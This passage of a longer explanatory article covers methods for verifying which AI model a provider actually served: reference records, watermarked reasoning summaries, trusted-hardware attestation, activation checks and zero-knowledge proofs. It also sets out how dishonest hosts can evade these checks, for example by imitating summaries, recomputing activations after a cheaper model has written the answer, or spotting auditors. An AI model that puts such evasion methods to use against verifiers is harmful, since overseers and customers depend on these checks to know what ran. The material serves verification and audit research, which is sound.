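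Outsiders can do even this only while the developer allows it. Anthropic required evaluators of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to run its private puzzles on those terms. Anthropic later temporarily withdrew the model, and nobody could repeat the tests during that time. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover it.

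Developers and intermediaries can also make monitoring more expensive. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter suddenly required a minimum of 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one. At the prices they assume, this minimum would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from 14 cents to about $1.70 a year, which is still very cheap. If a service stopped returning logprobs, the tester would have to fall back on a method like B3IT.

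A stored record of the evaluated version's answers could serve as the missing reference in place of a copy of the weights. An outside tester with access before launch could save logprobs, or replies to prompts where the model's top choices for the next token are nearly tied, then repeat the requests on the public service. Matching results would be evidence that the company released the version the tester had examined. The developer could also publish such a record with its system card, or make a cryptographic commitment to the hidden weights. However, Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer who knows the test prompts can tune a new version to give the old answers to them. A tester would need to keep the prompts secret and make them look like normal traffic.

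In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a way to build a reference into the service. Many reasoning models show users a summary of their reasoning. Before launch, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and secretly assigns it a list of about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it writes summaries. Later, anyone can send the auditor a summary and the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. The auditor counts the words from that model's list and checks whether the count is normal for that model.

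In tests on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the method detected 97.5% to 100% of swaps on average, depending on the type of task, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the pair of models that was hardest to tell apart, it detected 87.4%. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate on mathematics tasks to 79%. In the most successful attack, the researchers trained a substitute model to imitate the genuine model's summaries, and the auditor accepted 62.9% of the fakes.

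The developer has to cooperate by giving the auditor access and running the add-on. The check covers only the summary, so a dishonest service could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

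## Can hardware or cryptography prove which model answered?

A host that cooperates can supply evidence about the computation behind an answer as well as the text. If the model is closed, its developer first has to fix which weights are at issue without revealing them. Heron's developer can do this with a commitment. It picks a long random number $r$, joins it to the weights $W$ and publishes the hash:

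$$C = H(W \,\|\, r)$$

The developer can't later find other weights that give the same $C$, and nobody can recover the weights from $C$. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. Without it, anyone who suspected Heron was a copy of some public model could hash that model and compare the result with $C$.

A commitment alone doesn't prove which model a developer ran, because the developer could publish $C$ and then answer customers with a cheaper model. Further evidence must show that the committed weights produced both the published test results and the answer a customer received. It can come from trusted hardware, from someone who holds the weights and repeats the computation, or from a cryptographic proof.

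### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a machine that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel and AMD build TEEs into processors, and NVIDIA has a matching mode for GPUs. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how hosts use them to serve models. In outline:

1. The host publishes its serving software and the hash of the finished program.
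2. As the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software that it loads.
3. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The client checks the signature, compares the hashes with the published ones and only then sends an encrypted prompt.

The client should also supply a random number for the hardware to sign along with the hashes, or the host could replay an old attestation.

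In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the GPU does its usual arithmetic, so TEEs work with large models and ordinary inference engines. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100. Cai and colleagues favour TEEs partly because they add much less overhead than cryptographic proofs.

In exchange, the client has to trust the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the guarantee depends on the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). The guarantee also doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as outside the H100's protection. This exclusion matters because the host suspected of cheating has physical access to the machine.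 But a host that wants to save money across a whole fleet by swapping models would have to tamper with many machines, and may not find this worthwhile.

### Do attestations cover the weights?

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured, and Miller describes the certificates in today's services as showing which code is running. A valid attestation can also imply that the right weights are loaded, if the measured code contains the hash of Heron's weights and loads only files that match it. But if the code just downloads "heron-70b" by name, the attestation is valid whatever files are at that address.

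Weights can also change after start-up. NEAR AI, which sells inference in TEEs, uses the SGLang engine, which has a route for updating a running server's weights. An administrator password is supposed to protect this route, but NEAR AI's configurations never set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker got past NEAR AI's proxy through a second bug, reached one of the administrator routes and ran malicious code. Code with that much access could presumably also have replaced the model while the attestation from start-up stayed valid. In August, reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had noted that the routes needed no password, but they missed the two flaws that the attacker combined.

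For this incident, Miller links to the configuration file of a copy of GLM-5.3-Flash whose name suggests 4-bit weights. A customer would therefore need the hash of that copy and some evidence of how the copy relates to the version the developer evaluated.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published papers on private inference, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the technique. In Anthropic's scheme from June 2025, as noze summarises it, a security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match. This keeps altered software from reading the prompts. But a company can provide private inference with any model. Customers can't tell from measurements of start-up code which weights the machine loads afterwards, unless that code checks the weights too.

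Other failures that month had little to do with the chips. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI hosts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts, apparently including Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Phala's breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. At the reseller Venice, the key for encrypting answers was sent unencrypted, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed this. The only professional audit of the software had been a 2025 audit of dstack, a component these services share.

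### Repeating the computation

Someone who holds the weights can run the prompt and answer through their own copy of the model and check whether its internal values match the host's. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. But storing the host's values in full takes a lot of space, and rounding differences prevent an exact match.

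*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) handles both problems by keeping only the largest activations (intermediate results), which rounding affects least. At every 32nd token, the host saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and encodes them as a polynomial. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations for those tokens.

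A computer stores each activation as significant digits and an exponent that gives its size. The checker recomputes the activations and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ by too much on average. At most 28 exponents differed when the same model ran on different GPUs and attention software, compared with at least 125 when the models were different. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67.

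The tests covered models of up to 70 billion weights and produced no errors. However, Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at the spread of honest results, which partly explains why there were no false alarms. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit copies was also so small that they expect to distinguish the two reliably only when the host and checker use the same set-up.

The developers of the reasoning model INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC to check training data generated on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that validators could check the work up to 100 times faster than the strangers produced it. The strangers were paid for valid batches and penalised for invalid ones. Because they didn't know which batches the validators would sample, cheating on any of them was risky.

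A host can pass this kind of check by writing the answer with a small model, then running the real model once over the finished text to get genuine activations. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) argue that such a host still has to do the computation it wanted to avoid. But by their estimate, processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so the host could still save money.

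Their Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the random choice of each token too. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each logit $z_i$ and taking the largest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

A random number generator produces the noise, and anyone who knows its starting value, the seed, can reproduce that noise. If host and checker share the seed, the answer is almost fixed in advance. Suppose Heron gives "blue" a logit of 2.0 and "green" 1.5, the temperature $T$ is 1, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "blue" and 0.9 for "green". Adding the noise to the logits gives 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest host returns "green". A host that returns "blue" gets a score of 0.3, the difference between the totals. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages for honest set-ups.

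With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false-alarm rates up to 1%. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 against 4-bit copies after 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and can detect a 4-bit copy from two tokens, but it doesn't check the choice of token.

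The largest model the researchers tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the hardest to check. Once the checker allowed for several types of GPU, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The researchers left one engine out of the honest group because its ordinary rounding differences were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Another checker might have included that engine and been unable to detect the cache.

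Customers can use Token-DiFR on open models today by requesting answers at temperature 0, which requires no seed, but a dishonest host could run the right model at that temperature and a different one at others. To check answers at other temperatures, customers need the host to let them set the seed and to disclose how it samples. Both DiFR methods also require the model's weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or an auditor it gives access to, can use them on that model.

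### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the weights. The checker doesn't repeat the computation. Instead, random numbers make errors very likely to show. Take a host that claims this multiplication of weights by activations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17\\39\end{pmatrix}$$

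The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and combines the results: $2 \times 17 + 3 \times 39 = 151$. Combining the rows of the weights in the same way gives 11 and 16, and $11 \times 5 + 16 \times 6$ is also 151. If the host had claimed 40 instead of 39, the first total would have been 154. The checker can reuse the 11 and 16 for later checks, as long as the host never learns the random numbers.

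If the weights don't need to be secret, stored values can help a client check which model answered. In *Maverick* (2026), a client checks the output of Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 gigabytes, with 3.3 gigabytes of stored data, mostly the model's embedding table and what the paper calls "challenge projections". The server does no extra work. But someone has to prepare that data from the weights, so the method suits open models best.

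A proof that anyone can check later, without the weights, takes much more work. The host commits to the weights and to a record of the whole computation. The proof's random numbers come from a hash of those commitments, so the host can't choose numbers that suit a false record. The proof also has to cover steps that aren't multiplications, and the host usually replaces those steps with lookups in fixed tables.

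In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Ong and colleagues give 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, probably by mistake. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight version and found that checking took only a few seconds. The table compares that measurement with those for two systems from November 2026.

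| System and model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds per pass | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | About 110 tokens a second, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a protocol that needs far less computation. It commits to the model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. The protocol relies on assumptions about how models behave rather than on cryptographic assumptions, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

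Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve. It runs on a single H100 and takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). One earlier system had proved this model's output, but it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is faster because it proves 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. *Maverick* reports 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, so by that measure it takes less work to prove than Qwen2.5-32B.

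Constantin writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a narrower guarantee. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the host has cut a reply short. Solberg is describing a competitor, but also credits it with smaller proofs and with hiding the weights, which Sable doesn't do.

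Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including sampling and the point where the text stops, for up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. The proofs gradually leak the model's weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so Solberg intends the current version for open models.

### Proving the model that customers use

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because cryptographic proofs need exact arithmetic. FlashProve's integer version picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's picks a different top token at 13.7% of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. The effect on benchmarks is smaller, with Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K.

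Solberg answers that the host should serve the integer version itself and report that version's accuracy. The proof then applies to the exact model customers get, but the developer's published scores are for a different version, as they are with a quantized copy.

Song objects that hosts won't give up their fast floating-point engines. If they run those engines and prove an integer version afterwards, the two versions will sometimes produce different tokens when the top candidates have nearly equal scores. An honest host then won't be able to produce a proof, and that failure itself reveals something about the hidden computation. FlashProve-Next therefore leaves the engine unchanged, records its intermediate results and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct within the rounding error expected of each step.

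If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, the chance that $k$ random samples all miss it is

$$(1 - \sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this is $2^{-105}$. Even a host that could retry $2^{64}$ times would have about a $2^{-41}$ chance of succeeding, or one in two trillion. The default settings take 105 samples in each of three groups, but they guarantee nothing about a host that gets just under half of the computation wrong on every response. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending the request to a smaller model, makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. The main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that these proofs hide the weights was still unfinished.

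### IMMACULATE's random audits

Guo and colleagues reduce the work by having the host prove only a few answers. The developer commits to a full-precision version of the model. With each answer, the host sends the customer a commitment to the logits used to choose each token. An auditor poses as a customer, then reveals who they are after receiving an answer and demands a proof. The host recomputes the answer at full precision, keeping the same tokens, and proves how far the committed logits are from the recomputed ones.

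The researchers flag a request if too many of its tokens have a large gap. The rule flags 42% to 99% of requests that a smaller model answered, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit copy. A low rate is enough if the auditor checks many requests. If a host cheats on a tenth of requests and the rule flags 1% of those, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the host. As with random checks of a quantized file's blocks, 3,000 audits have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

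To protect honest hosts, Guo and colleagues would ignore up to three flags a day, which lowers the daily chance of catching a cheating host to somewhat over 30%. The chance that such a host escapes detection for a whole month is still less than 1 in 40,000.

The estimated false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 per request. This estimate extends a fitted curve well beyond the data, which covered only a few thousand honest requests, none of them flagged. The method also fails if the host can recognise the auditor before answering.

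Saving the logits slowed the service by at most 1% on models of up to 70 billion weights. The prototype runs its proofs inside an Intel TEE, so customers would still have to trust Intel, although the abstract describes audits "without trusted hardware". The proofs run 400 to 900 times slower than normal inference on a GPU. Guo and colleagues' design also allows zero-knowledge proofs, which require much more computation.

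### Proving the evaluation too

The same tools could link a developer's test results to the model it serves. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees this as a use for FlashProve, since outside evaluators could confirm that they are testing the served model. An evaluator would collect a proof with every answer, and the developer would publish the commitment $C$ beside the scores. Customers could then check that the proofs that come with their own answers refer to the same $C$. If the developer had tested an earlier snapshot, the two commitments would differ.

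Trusted hardware could do this with less overhead. A protected machine would load the weights and the test questions, run the test and sign an attestation containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and testing code. The developer and the evaluator would not have to reveal the weights or the questions to each other. The machines that serve customers would need to produce a second attestation with the same hash for the weights.

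Proving answers to short tests is affordable. At Sable's speed and price, proving answers to GSM8K's 1,319 problems would take one GPU about 34 hours and cost about $84, assuming 4,096 tokens per problem. Long reasoning is harder to prove. Moonshot's version of the AIME test, for example, allows 98,304 tokens per answer, six times the longest text that Solberg has proved.

A proof about weights also leaves out much of what a safety test measures. Song's commitment covers hidden prompts and sampling rules, but the first version excludes separate classifiers and text written by other models. The proof would therefore not cover a refusal rate that depends on such a classifier, as Claude Fable 5's did. A developer could also still test 27 variants and announce the best score, although it would then have to serve that variant.

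### Why would a host agree?

A host that saves money by swapping models doesn't want to prove which model answered, and for an honest host, proof adds expense without improving the answers. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice still advertise their use of TEEs, though mainly for privacy. Miller puts TEE hosts' share of OpenRouter's traffic at 0.5% or less.

Honest hosts may also want to use the checks to find their own faults. Karvonen and colleagues point to the bugs that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before Anthropic found them. A company can run Token-DiFR on its own traffic without revealing its weights, and it needs to check only a small sample to notice a fault that affects many requests.

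Buyers and governments could also require such proofs. Constantin mentions that regulators might use them to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. Regulators would need more than valid proofs for the replies they examined, because the same chips could be running another model for requests that came without proofs.
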